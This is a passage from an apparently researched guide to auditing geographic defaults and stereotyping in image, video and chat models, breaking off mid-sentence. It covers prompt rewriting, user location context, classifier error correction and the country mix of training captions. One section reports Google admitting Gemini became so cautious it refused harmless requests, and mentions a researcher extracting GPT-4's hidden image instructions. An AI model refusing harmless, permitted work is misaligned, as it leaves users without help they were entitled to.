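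Gemini's answers matched the majority view of three people on 86 per cent of 240 questions about objects and backgrounds. Its affluence ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with ratings by people from the country shown. But the researchers couldn't find enough raters in Nigeria, one of the three countries that looked poorest, so that check leaves it out. The lists of answers also have gaps. For example, the only options for cars are "sedan" and "SUV", which leaves out hatchbacks.

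Every GeoDiv prompt names a country, so the study doesn't measure geographic defaults. An auditor could still ask its questions about 250 images generated from the prompt "a house", then find the country whose GeoDiv images have the most similar mix of walls, roofs and roads.

Asking a vision model about the walls in a picture is probably safer than asking about nationality. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two vision models which of two attributes each picture had. For 35 stereotypes about nationality, the prompts described a scene without naming a nationality, and the models answered "neither" for 86 and 93 per cent of the pictures. Even when the prompts named the nationality, the judging model could rarely identify it in both versions of a scene. A model that seldom recognises any nationality will report a low default rate whether or not there is a default.

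### Comparing a country with its parts

A default can also exist within a country. "A street in the USA" names a country but leaves out whether the street is in Manhattan or in a desert town. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026), in *AI's Blind Spots*, tested what two open models, FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, assume in this case. They asked for street-view photographs of each of the 50 states, each state capital and "USA", with 150 pictures per prompt. They then calculated embeddings and compared the sets by Fréchet distance, which has two parts:

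distance = squared gap between the two averages + a term for the difference in spread

A small distance means that two sets of images look alike on average and vary in similar ways. For FLUX.1, the state closest to "USA" was New Jersey, at 332, and the furthest was Hawaii, at 2,595. For Stable Diffusion, the closest was Illinois, at 414, and the furthest was Arizona, at 3,353. Alaska and Nevada were also among the five furthest states for one model or the other. The pictures for "USA" mostly showed dense city streets.

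Both models can draw the rest of the country when asked, but they leave out most states when the prompt says only "USA". States that are near each other or have similar landscapes often ended up in the same cluster, and FLUX.1 grouped Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah together, so the models do associate different states with different landscapes. The same gap between what a model can produce and what it produces by default occurs with emergency numbers, and in images it affects streets and buildings.

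The ranking alone doesn't prove that the models leave places out. Hawaii would be further than Illinois from even a perfectly balanced set, because Hawaii looks less like the average state. A fairer baseline would pool three pictures from each of the 50 states and measure every state's distance from that pool. If the "USA" pictures are much further from Hawaii than the pool is, the model is showing too narrow a range of the country. The researchers don't report this comparison, and the content of the pictures is stronger evidence than the ranking.

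The expected share of city streets also depends on the reference distribution. About four in five Americans live in urban areas, so an image set that matched the population would contain far more city streets than one that gave every state an equal share. But urban areas include suburbs and small cities, which images of dense downtown streets don't represent. FLUX.1's closest capitals included Jackson and Little Rock, which aren't big cities, so "metropolitan" may describe Stable Diffusion's default better than FLUX.1's.

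The models drew some small state capitals as other places. FLUX.1 drew Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre with European architecture, and Stable Diffusion drew Olympia, Washington, with buildings like those of ancient Greece. The names probably caused these errors, since Frankfort sounds like Frankfurt. An auditor who saw only the distances could confuse these mistakes about named places with geographic defaults.

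*GeoFidelity-Bench* (2026) compares generated street views with real ones at the scale of a city block. When prompts named only the city, the images included broad features such as tropical plants, European street widths or Tokyo-style signs, but often lacked the right kerbs, lane markings and shopfronts. Adding the street and neighbourhood names brought the layout of road, buildings, plants and sky only slightly closer to the real photographs.

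*Exposing Blindspots*, by Seo, Choi and colleagues, looked for a default country by comparing sets of images. The researchers gave five open models prompts on subjects such as houses, food, farmers and weddings, naming either one of six countries or none. They clustered the images by their CLIP embeddings and compared how each set was spread over the clusters. The images from prompts with no country had a similarity score of 0.89 with the American ones, the highest of any pair and just ahead of the pair of China and Korea at 0.888.

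The six countries were China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. Because the United States was the only Western country, the test can't distinguish an American default from a general Western one. Pictures of India were also often close to those from prompts that named no country, which fits the high ratings from Indian residents in 2023. But both results could have causes other than a default to India. For example, the pictures from prompts without a country consistently looked modern, and modern city streets may look similar in many countries.

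### Newer models, editing and video

Dai and colleagues also tested two current commercial models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Given "a woman in a wedding dress standing beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony", both drew a white couple, as did Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image. On prompts that left an attribute open, all four models averaged more than 3 on a stereotype scale from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 scored highest (3.49), although 99.6 per cent of its pictures matched what the prompt explicitly asked for. The scores are high partly because the researchers kept only prompts for which Qwen-Image had already produced stereotypes. Most of those prompts concern jobs, gender and race, so the scores don't show which country the models assume.

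The study also suggests that users who dislike a default can't always override it by naming what they want. When all three of Qwen-Image's pictures from an open prompt showed the stereotype, the model followed 97 per cent of requests that agreed with the stereotype but only 54 per cent of requests for the opposite. If the same is true of places, naming a country will help least where the default is strongest. Nobody has tested this for places at a similar scale.

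The language of the prompt may matter less for pictures than for text. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) scored pictures from six systems for the social values they expressed, such as individualism. Changing the country in the prompt from the United States to China shifted the scores more than changing the prompt's language did, but the study didn't measure which country the pictures showed.

An image-editing model starts from a picture already set in a place, so a geographic default shows up as drift away from that place. Seo and colleagues prompted these models five times in a row to make a picture represent a given subject in a given country. CLIPScore stayed flat or rose slightly, but ratings by reviewers from those countries fell sharply. The models tended to add flags or change colours but leave buildings and clothes unchanged. They kept American scenes photographic but often turned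 scenes of other countries into drawings or paintings.

Models that edit portraits also change the people in them. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) reports lighter skin in 62 to 71 per cent of edited portraits, depending on the model. The rate was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black people and 44 per cent for white people. An auditor who edits pictures to create test material should check that only the intended details have changed.

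Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, asked OpenAI's Sora 2 for clips of 500 tourist attractions and compared them with photographs. Quality was fairly even across regions and depended only weakly on how famous the attraction was. This is encouraging about how the model depicts places, but because the prompts named the attractions, it isn't evidence about the model's defaults. A model could depict every landmark well and still set every street scene in Los Angeles when the prompt gives no location.

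*CultureScore* (Rani, Dai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a default. The researchers asked Veo 3.1 Fast, LTX-2 and Wan 2.2 for videos of scenes from ten countries and used a vision model to check people, gestures and settings against the culture described. The best model, Wan 2.2, got 56.8 per cent right overall. One version of each prompt left out the country, so that "Muslim Indian family" became "Muslim family". The researchers describe models as relying too heavily on the country's name. But a video of a Muslim family in Turkey is a correct response to the shorter prompt. A low score there shows that the model didn't assume India, but not which country it assumed instead.

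The table lists what each study's prompts allow an auditor to conclude about defaults.

| Study | Did any prompts leave the place open? | Evidence about a default |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, resident ratings | Yes, half of them | Pictures fit the United States best, then India |
| Hall and colleagues | Yes, one type of three | No region stands out, on objects that vary little |
| Seo and colleagues | Yes | Closest to the United States, out of six countries |
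| Beneduce and colleagues | Only the place within the United States | City streets stand for the country |
| Rani and colleagues | Yes, one type of three | Fit with the omitted country only |
| Sureddy and colleagues | No | None |
| Basu and colleagues, GeoDiv | No | None |
| Liu and Zhang | No | None |

For services that rewrite prompts, such as those Urman and colleagues studied, the audit results describe the whole system, not just the image model.

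### Correcting a classifier that guesses the country

None of these studies reports the share of open-prompt pictures that show each country, which an auditor needs for a representation ratio. An auditor can have a classifier, often a vision model, predict the country of every picture, but the raw count will be wrong because the classifier will miss some pictures of a country and wrongly assign others to it.

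Suppose a classifier labels 70 per cent of a model's houses American. On test pictures, it correctly labels 95 per cent of American houses, but also labels 20 per cent of houses from other countries American. The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives, is

true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

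Suppose a classifier labels 70 per cent of a model's generated houses as American. If it correctly identifies 95 per cent of the American houses and mislabels 20 per cent of the others, the true American share is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 67 per cent. Out of 1,000 houses, 667 are American, and the classifier labels 633 of them correctly. It also mislabels 67 of the other 333, which brings the total to 700. If the false-positive rate is 50 per cent instead, the same total implies a true share of (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 44 per cent, so most of the houses are not American.

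The correction depends on accurate estimates of the classifier's error rates. If the auditor tests the classifier on 100 houses from other countries and it mislabels 20, the false-positive rate could plausibly be between 12 and 28 per cent, and the true share between 63 and 70 per cent. If it mislabels 50, the true share could be between 29 and 55 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the detection rate and the false-positive rate are close, because the formula then divides by a small number.

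The false-positive rate also depends on the countries in the test set. A classifier may mistake half of Canadian houses for American ones but few Nigerian houses. If the auditor tests it on houses from all over the world, she might measure a rate of 20 per cent. If the model's non-American houses are mostly Canadian and Australian, the actual rate might be 50 per cent, and she will report that 67 per cent of the model's houses are American when only 44 per cent are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns of the same problem in finding content that breaks a platform's rules. Error rates from a convenient test set can be wrong for the items being measured, which makes the correction wrong too.

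A suitable test set for the classifier is hard to build because a generated house has no true country. Photographs of real houses do, but they may differ from generated pictures in ways that affect the classifier. The auditor could name a country in the prompt, but the resulting houses are likely to be more stereotyped and easier to recognise, which would make the classifier look better than it is. The most defensible option may be to have people from several countries label a random sample of the open-prompt pictures, allowing "could be in several countries" as an answer. The auditor needs a new sample for each image model, since a classifier that does well on one model's pictures may do worse on another's.

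Classifiers can also rely on the wrong evidence. *GeoBiaset* (2026) tests this by inserting people of different apparent races into the same street scene and checking whether models change their guess about where the photograph was taken. It also notes that widely used geotagged photo datasets contain too many images from Western regions. A classifier that judges by faces would label a street American or Kenyan according to who is standing in it, so an audit of houses and roads should use pictures without people where possible.

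False positives distort the results most for countries that rarely appear. Suppose a country has 0.5 per cent of the reference distribution but only 0.1 per cent of the model's pictures, a representation ratio of 0.2. If a classifier catches 90 per cent of the country's pictures and wrongly assigns 1 per cent of all other pictures to it, the measured share will be about 1.1 per cent. That gives a ratio of about 2.2, so the country seems overrepresented when it is actually underrepresented.

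## Testing whether prompt rewriting or user context adds the place

If the prompt "a house" keeps producing American houses, the developer needs to know whether to retrain the image model or edit a few lines of instructions. She can't tell from the images alone, because either the rewriting step or the image model could have added the country. In a chat service, the country could also come from the system prompt, saved facts about the user or an estimate of the user's location.

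Urman and colleagues built WORLDVIEW, a set of 8,960 prompts, to examine the rewriting step on its own. It starts from 280 short English prompts that name no place. They describe everyday scenes, such as "a living room", in 14 areas that include housing, religion, policing and advertising. Each prompt also has 31 versions that name a place and are written in a language people use there. The version for Italy, for example, is "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. Switzerland has three versions, in German, French and Italian. The versions for the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Australia are in English.

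The researchers sent every prompt to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They had planned to include xAI's system, but its API stopped returning rewritten prompts around March 2026.

### Two scores for rewritten prompts

Linguists call a form marked when it adds something to the ordinary form, as "lioness" adds an ending to "lion". In WORLDVIEW the ordinary form is the rewritten open prompt. The markedness score compares its embedding with that of the rewritten prompt for the same scene in a named place:

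markedness = 1 − cosine similarity (rewritten open prompt, rewritten prompt with a place)

The score is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction, and it rises as the meanings of the two texts grow further apart. The researchers averaged the score over the scenes.

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. The United Kingdom was second lowest, at 0.24 to 0.35, and Germany was third. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest average, reaching 0.47 with DALL-E 3, and averages for places in the Middle East and North Africa were nearly as high.

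Low American scores could mean either that the rewriting models already assume the United States, so naming the country changes little, or that they write scenes that could be anywhere, whether or not the prompt names the country. Imagen turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, which fits almost any coast. The score also shows only which of the tested places is nearest, and WORLDVIEW leaves out Canada. Chance adds some distance too, because the analysis uses one rewrite per prompt, and a model that rewrites "a living room" twice will probably describe two different rooms. Urman and colleagues published the rewritten prompts, so an auditor could read the 280 open ones from each system and count how many contain a detail that points to one country.

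The flattening score measures something else, which is whether the rewriting model uses the same few words for a place whatever the scene. The researchers listed the words that the model added for each place and gave a high weight to words that were common for that place and rare for the others. They then took the average of two shares:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the different added words with weights in the top quarter for that system. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Suppose a model adds 200 different words to the prompts for an invented country, and 36 of them have weights in the top quarter. If 252 of the 280 rewritten prompts contain one of the top ten words, prevalence is 0.18, spread is 0.90 and the score is 0.54.

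Switzerland and Finland scored highest. All three Swiss versions were above 0.48 in every system, and Finland in Swedish reached 0.55 with GPT-Image. The models added few distinctive words for these places, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of the prompts. For Switzerland the words included "alps", "chalet" and "snow". GPT-Image rewrote a request for a lawyer in Finland to include snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag. DALL-E 3 added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a request for an opposition politician in Australia. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

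Every prompt that contributes to the flattening score names a place, so the score measures stereotyped depiction. Only the markedness score provides evidence of a default, and that evidence is indirect.

### Giving both prompts to the same image model

The more a rewritten prompt differed from the open version, the more the finished picture tended to differ too. The correlation between the two differences was 0.27 for DALL-E 3, 0.28 for GPT-Image and 0.50 for Imagen. This doesn't prove that the rewriting caused the differences in the pictures, because an image model that learned from similar data might put a chalet in a Swiss scene without the rewriting.

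Urman and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes. They gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two open image models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, and kept all other settings the same. They did this for the open prompts and for the four places with English prompts. A vision model then described each picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

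When FLUX.2 received the rewritten prompts, the descriptions for all four places moved further from those of the open prompts. With SDXL, this happened for three of the four, and the change for India was not statistically significant. But with FLUX.2 the distance increased most for the United States (from a median of 0.53 to 0.63), where rewriting added the least distinctive vocabulary, so some of the distance probably comes from ordinary detail unrelated to place.

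Changes in particular words are better evidence. The table gives the share of picture descriptions that contain each word.

| Image model | Place | Word | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| FLUX.2 | United Kingdom | rain | 0% | 8.8% |
| FLUX.2 | Australia | desert | 0% | 14.3% |
| FLUX.2 | United States | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |
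| FLUX.2 | India | kurta | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| SDXL | United Kingdom | union | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| SDXL | India | doorway | 19.7% | 5.9% |

Since the image model was the same in both columns, the extra flags and deserts must come from the rewritten text. India is a partial exception, because both image models produced cultural markers such as bindis and dhotis when given the original prompts.

The flattening scores for these pictures also rose, by 52 per cent for the United Kingdom with FLUX.2 and by 1 per cent for the United States. The published scores go as high as 1.29, though an average of two shares can't exceed 1. An appendix describes the score as prevalence plus spread, so the researchers probably left out the division by two. That omission wouldn't affect the percentage changes.

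The ablation shows that one small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, wrote prompts that made two open image models draw more stereotyped pictures of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. It doesn't measure how much the same prompts change pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image, which might draw the Union Jack without them. It also doesn't show whether rewriting adds a country to a prompt like "a living room", because the word counts come from prompts that already named one.

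### Separating language from place

The open prompts are all in English, but most of the versions that name a place are in another language. A high markedness score for Finland could therefore come from the country, from the Finnish language or from translation. DALL-E 3 and Imagen translated every prompt into English when rewriting it. GPT-Image returned 52.6 per cent of its rewritten prompts in other languages, which the researchers then machine-translated into English. The American and British versions needed no translation, which may have lowered their scores.

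Prompt language can't explain the whole ranking. Germany, with prompts in German, scored lower than Australia and India, whose prompts were in English. Switzerland's high flattening scores hardly depended on which of its three languages the prompt used.

Urman and colleagues also ran a small follow-up on Switzerland, with three kinds of prompt for the same 280 scenes:

- the prompt in German, French or Italian, with no rewriting
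- the prompt in English with "in Switzerland" added, with no rewriting
- GPT-Image's rewritten version of that English prompt

The second and third conditions differ only in the rewriting. The researchers report a median distance of 0.78 for the rewriting step with SDXL and 0.69 with FLUX.2, and the distinctive words it added included "lederhosen" and "fondue". Changing only the language produced words with no obvious connection to Switzerland, such as "billboard" and "stovetop". Changing both the language and the rewriting gave slightly larger distances, 0.85 to 0.89 with SDXL and 0.71 to 0.75 with FLUX.2.

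The added words support the claim that rewriting makes pictures of Switzerland more stereotyped even when the language stays the same. The distances are harder to interpret, because in the main ablation SDXL's pictures for the four English-language places were already 0.60 to 0.78 away from the open ones without any rewriting. The follow-up also rewrote only the English prompt, so it doesn't cover a user in Zurich whose German prompt is rewritten.

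A fuller design would vary both language and place. The auditor would write "a living room" in English and in Italian, each with and without "in Italy", and send all four prompts through the rewriting model. WORLDVIEW lacks the Italian prompt with no country, which would show the default an Italian user gets.

### "Traditional" kitchens and green pastures

In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of a couple cooking at home and a group playing soccer in a park, for each of 208 countries. The word "traditional" appeared in 88.46 per cent of the rewritten cooking prompts and 4.33 per cent of the rewritten soccer prompts, though none of the original prompts contained it. People wore traditional clothing in 52.88 per cent of the cooking pictures, and at least one person did in 27.4 per cent of the soccer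 pictures.

The number of rewritten prompts with the word "traditional" doesn't closely match the number of pictures with traditional dress. About 184 cooking prompts had the word, but only 110 cooking pictures showed traditional dress. In the example that Alsudais prints, the word describes a Saudi dish as well as the couple's clothes. For soccer, 57 pictures included traditional dress but only nine rewritten prompts had the word, so at least 48 of those pictures got the clothing some other way. The image model may have added it, or the rewritten prompts may have described it in other words. One soccer prompt included an instruction that the clothes should suit the sport "while also reflecting their cultural context". Without pictures from the original prompts, the study can't separate the two causes.

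In *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) compared DALL-E 3's pictures of dairy and pig farms with and without prompt rewriting. They generated 4,800 pictures, 100 for each of 48 prompts, and added an instruction not to change the text to half the prompts. With normal rewriting, "A dairy farm." gave cows on pasture every time, and 99 per cent of the pig farms had pigs outdoors. When the instruction blocked rewriting, 60 per cent of dairy pictures showed cows indoors and 96 per cent of pig pictures showed pigs indoors behind metal railings. So the image model was likely to draw an indoor farm unless rewriting added green fields to the prompt.

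The researchers repeated the test with country names. The table covers the prompt "A dairy farm in" followed by the country.

| Country | Pasture in pictures, rewriting on | Pasture in pictures, rewriting blocked | Cows with pasture in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90–100% | 4% | under 3% |
| Germany | 90–100% | 6% | no current figure |
| New Zealand | 90–100% | 29% | 99% |

Rewriting made the three countries look almost the same. Blocking it restored the right order and made the pictures of American farms far more accurate, but it made those of New Zealand farms much less accurate. An auditor who checked only New Zealand would have concluded that rewriting makes the pictures more accurate.

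IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (2026) reported these results again in November. Its figures, 94 per cent for dairy farms on pasture and 91 per cent for pigs outdoors, come from prompting DALL-E 3 to show what most farms really look like. DALL-E 3 is no longer ChatGPT's default image generator, so the figures don't describe the current product.

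The instruction meant to block rewriting does not always work. In the farm study, it worked on nearly all plain prompts but not on those that asked for a realistic picture. *Human asymmetries in AI art*, a study of where DALL-E 3 places people in simple sketches, used a similar instruction and found that the system still often changed the prompts. An auditor who uses the instruction therefore has to read the returned prompt for every picture.

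Researchers with access to both versions of a system can randomly assign users to one or the other. In *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues gave 1,891 people DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting, without telling them which. Participants had ten tries to reproduce a target picture. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*, rewriting removed nearly 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. The task did not involve places, but the same design would work for testing them.

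### Location, memory and settings in chat products

Text assistants also receive words that the user didn't type. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from their IP address. A request for good restaurants nearby can then become a search for "top restaurants San Francisco". If memory is on, ChatGPT can also add saved facts to the search, such as that the user is vegan. Sharing the device's more precise location is optional and off by default.

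A place added from user context can look just like a default. Simon Willison, a software developer, published a screenshot from November 2024 in which the whole prompt is "weather" and ChatGPT gives the forecast for Half Moon Bay, California. An auditor in California who ran that prompt could easily mistake the product's use of her location for an American default.

Other services pass on less. DuckDuckGo sends the models behind its Duck.ai chat service the date, the user's time zone and a preferred system of units, which it guesses from her IP address. It shares her city only if she turns that option on. Even these few details can hint at a country, since a user with American units and a Chicago time zone is probably in the United States.

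Less is public about interface language. Another OpenAI help page lists language, region and time-zone settings as data ChatGPT may share with outside apps a user connects, but this doesn't establish whether the language model receives those settings in an ordinary chat. An auditor can test this by changing only the interface language and repeating the same prompts.

In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) tested how models respond when a product supplies a location that the question doesn't need. They gave five models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and varied the user's stated location across 193 countries. They put the country in a short profile before the request, in the system prompt, or in both, and counted the answers that mentioned it. For example, when told that the user was in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B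 wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati.

Across the five models, the share of answers that mentioned the country ran from 9.3 to 22.3 per cent with the profile and from 3.8 to 21.6 per cent with the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 16.0 per cent of answers with the profile but only 3.8 per cent with the system prompt. An ordinary user may never see the profile or system prompt that caused the answer, unlike a cue in their own message.

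The system prompt also included the instruction to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged local references. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B with the profile are inconsistent, since 1,714 answers would be 8.9 per cent of 19,300, not the 22.3 per cent reported.

Col and Chan stress that Llama's rate with both methods, 31.7 per cent, is 793 times its rate with no location, 0.04 per cent. The lower rate is the chance that an answer mentions one particular country out of 193, which works out at about eight country mentions per 100 answers. Llama does name places when given no location, but the study wasn't designed to count which ones.

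The researchers also tried "Unknown" in place of a country, which raised Llama's rate to between 0.48 and 2.86 per cent. Some answers treated Unknown as a real place and referred to "Unknown locals". A template with an empty location field may therefore produce odd answers, but this control doesn't reveal a default country.

A location in the context should change some answers, such as the emergency number, but not others, such as a metaphor about time. The paired questions in *MAPLE* supply the place in the context and test whether answers change when they should. An audit needs both kinds of question, since a model could pass the first kind by always using the location and the second by always ignoring it.

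When the context includes no location, a product may have to ask for one. Wang and Suresh point out that frequent questions burden newcomers and international students who may not yet know the local terms.

### A correction that misfired

A developer can use the rewriting step or the system prompt to correct a default as well as to localize answers. The best-known case of a correction going wrong led Google to suspend Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts that Google called the pictures "embarrassing and wrong" and also admitted that Gemini had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Google blamed its tuning of the app. That could mean instructions to a rewriting model or further training of the image model, so outsiders can't tell from this explanation which component failed.

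OpenAI had tried something similar in July 2022, when it announced a change to DALL-E 2 for prompts that described people without giving race or gender. In December 2023 Derek Leben extracted instructions from GPT-4 that told it to give people in image descriptions different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". He and Vincent Conitzer reported that the rule was gone a month later. Equal probability is a reference distribution, like an equal share for every country, and it will be wrong for most scenes set in a particular time and place.

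Such a rule can also put all the variety into one picture, when spreading it across many would be reasonable. In January 2025 DALL-E 3 rewrote WORLDVIEW's prompt "a family" as a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. A rewriting model instructed to vary the country might likewise give a single house a Japanese roof and an American letterbox.

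### Changing one component at a time

To find the component that supplies a place, the auditor keeps everything else the same and changes one thing:

1. List every component that could contribute a place: the model version, system prompt, rewriting model, account, memory, interface language and network location. Record the setting of each.
2. Run the open prompts twice with nothing changed. The differences between the two runs are the noise that any real effect has to exceed.
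3. Change one component and run the same prompts again. Check in the returned text or the logs that the change took effect.
4. Compare the results prompt by prompt, then restore the component and move on to the next.

Matched pairs make the comparison more precise. Suppose an auditor runs each of 200 open prompts once with rewriting off and once with it on, then labels each picture as American or not.

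| | American with rewriting on | Not American with rewriting on |
|---|---|---|
| **American with rewriting off** | 50 | 10 |
| **Not American with rewriting off** | 50 | 90 |

The American share rises from 30 to 50 per cent. Only the 60 prompts whose label changed provide evidence about the effect, and 50 of them changed towards the United States. Under McNemar's test, which Urman and colleagues used for their word counts, such an uneven split would be extremely unlikely if changes in either direction were equally common. The 95 per cent margin for the 20-point rise is about 7 points either way, compared with about 9 if the test had used two separate sets of 200 prompts.

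An outside auditor often can't switch a component off, but she can compare the app with the API, a new account with one that has memories, or a connection in Madrid with one in Chicago. She can also give the rewritten prompts to a different image model, as Urman and colleagues did, but that tests only the text, not the product's own image model.

Effects measured one at a time may not add up. In Col and Chan's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 11.1 per cent of answers when both the profile and the system prompt contained it, less often than when only the profile did. The auditor should therefore start with the combination of settings that users actually get and remove components from it.

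## Tracing a default to the training data

If a country keeps appearing in a model's outputs after the auditor has switched off prompt rewriting and removed every clue about the user, the default comes from the model itself. The model learned it from data, so the next step is to count how often each country appears in that data. This is difficult because few web pages or pictures are labeled by country. Even a good count can show only that the same countries are common in the data and the outputs, not that the data caused the default.

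### Early counts for photographs

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) counted the pictures from each country in ImageNet and Open Images, two photograph collections widely used to train classifiers (programs that name what a picture shows). They inferred each picture's country from the text around it and from data linked to its web address.

About 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images could be traced to a country. More than 32 per cent of those came from the United States, and 60 per cent came from six countries in North America and Europe. A smaller proportion of ImageNet's 14 million pictures could be traced, and about 45 per cent of those were American. In each collection, China supplied 1 per cent of the traced pictures and India about 2 per cent. The untraced pictures may have come from a different mix of countries.

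The researchers also asked people in Hyderabad to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour. Failing to recognise an Indian wedding is different from having a geographic default. The researchers also did not retrain the classifier on different photographs to confirm that the training data caused the errors.

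### Finding the country in a caption

Image generators learn from much larger collections of pictures with captions. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu and colleagues estimated which countries the pictures in three of these collections come from, a procedure called geo-profiling. The collections were DataComp, Conceptual Captions and the English part of Re-LAION, a cleaned version of the LAION data that trained Stable Diffusion. For each of 20 subjects, such as houses, kitchens and flags, the researchers sampled up to a million pictures with that word in the caption. They then took four steps:

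1. Extract the place. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the caption and copies out any place name. It answers "no" if the caption has none, or only a continent or a vague region such as the Mediterranean.
2. Look it up. A program finds the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places and their countries.
3. Predict the country. Gemini reads the caption again, with the ten matches beside it, and chooses a country.
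4. Check the picture. A classifier discards pictures that don't show the subject, such as a portrait of the people who live in a house. For each subject, the researchers trained it on about 500 hand-labelled pictures and tested it on another 100.

Simply searching captions for place names works badly, because "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal and "Cambridge" may be in England or Massachusetts. The table gives the accuracy of the first three steps. Precision is the share of assigned countries that are correct, and recall is the share of captions with a place that the method assigns to the right country.

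| Test captions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 real LAION captions, labelled by hand | 91% | 93% |
| About 57,000 captions with a GeoNames town swapped in | 97% | 91% |
| 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with low GDP | 95% | 91% |

About one in eleven of the countries assigned to real captions is therefore wrong. That is too few to create the large imbalances the researchers found, and accuracy didn't fall sharply for the ten low-GDP countries. The lookup helps mainly with less famous towns. On the real captions, GPT-4 did slightly better without it, with precision and recall both at 93 per cent.

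### Which countries supply the located captions

A located caption is one from which the method can infer a country. Across the three collections, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supply 48.0 per cent of located captions. Africa, with about 19 per cent of the world's people, supplies 3.8 per cent, and South America, with about 5 per cent, supplies 1.8 per cent. Fifteen countries account for between 70.8 per cent (Conceptual Captions) and 77.2 per cent (Re-LAION) of located captions, depending on the collection.

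Captions in other languages have a different geographic distribution. The table shows each continent's percentage of located captions, averaged over the subjects. The last four columns come from the multilingual part of Re-LAION.

| Continent | Re-LAION English | DataComp | Conceptual Captions | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
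| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

South America's share is about 16 times as high in the Spanish captions as in the English ones. Africa gains almost nothing from the four extra languages, because none of them is widely spoken there. The researchers translated the non-English captions into English before looking for places, so translation errors may have affected the results. The Hindi captions cover only five of the 20 subjects.

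The number of located captions from a country had a correlation of 0.82 with its nominal GDP, the total size of its economy. Basu and colleagues conclude that wealthier countries appear more often, but in Re-LAION the correlation with GDP per person was only 0.22, so the size of a country's economy seems to matter more than how rich its people are. If the 0.82 is an ordinary correlation, not one based on ranks, the United States could account for much of it, because it has both the largest economy and the most captions.

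For houses, the correlation in Re-LAION was only 0.28. Of the house captions that could be located, 60.8 per cent were from Europe and only 22.0 per cent from North America. Property adverts may be the reason. One sample caption in the paper, in the style of a British estate agent, is for a four-bed detached house for sale in Rochester, and such adverts nearly always give the town.

A model that learned its default house from these captions should draw European houses more often than American ones. But Basu and colleagues note that open prompts often produced American features in the sample pictures from the 2023 resident-rating study. OpenAI has not released the training data for DALL-E 2, one of the two models in that study, so the mismatch is only suggestive. Still, the source of a default may be something other than located captions.

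The researchers also compared Re-LAION's located captions with real-world counts for eight subjects, using their threshold of 1.5 for the representation ratio. On average, 33.8 per cent of countries were underrepresented and 32.4 per cent were overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

### More pictures don't always mean more variety

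A country may have thousands of pictures of roads that all look alike. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. A program calculates how similar each picture is to every other, on a scale where identical pictures score 1, and puts the results in a square table. It divides the table by the number of pictures and calculates its eigenvalues (λ), which add up to 1 and reflect how the pictures cluster. The score is

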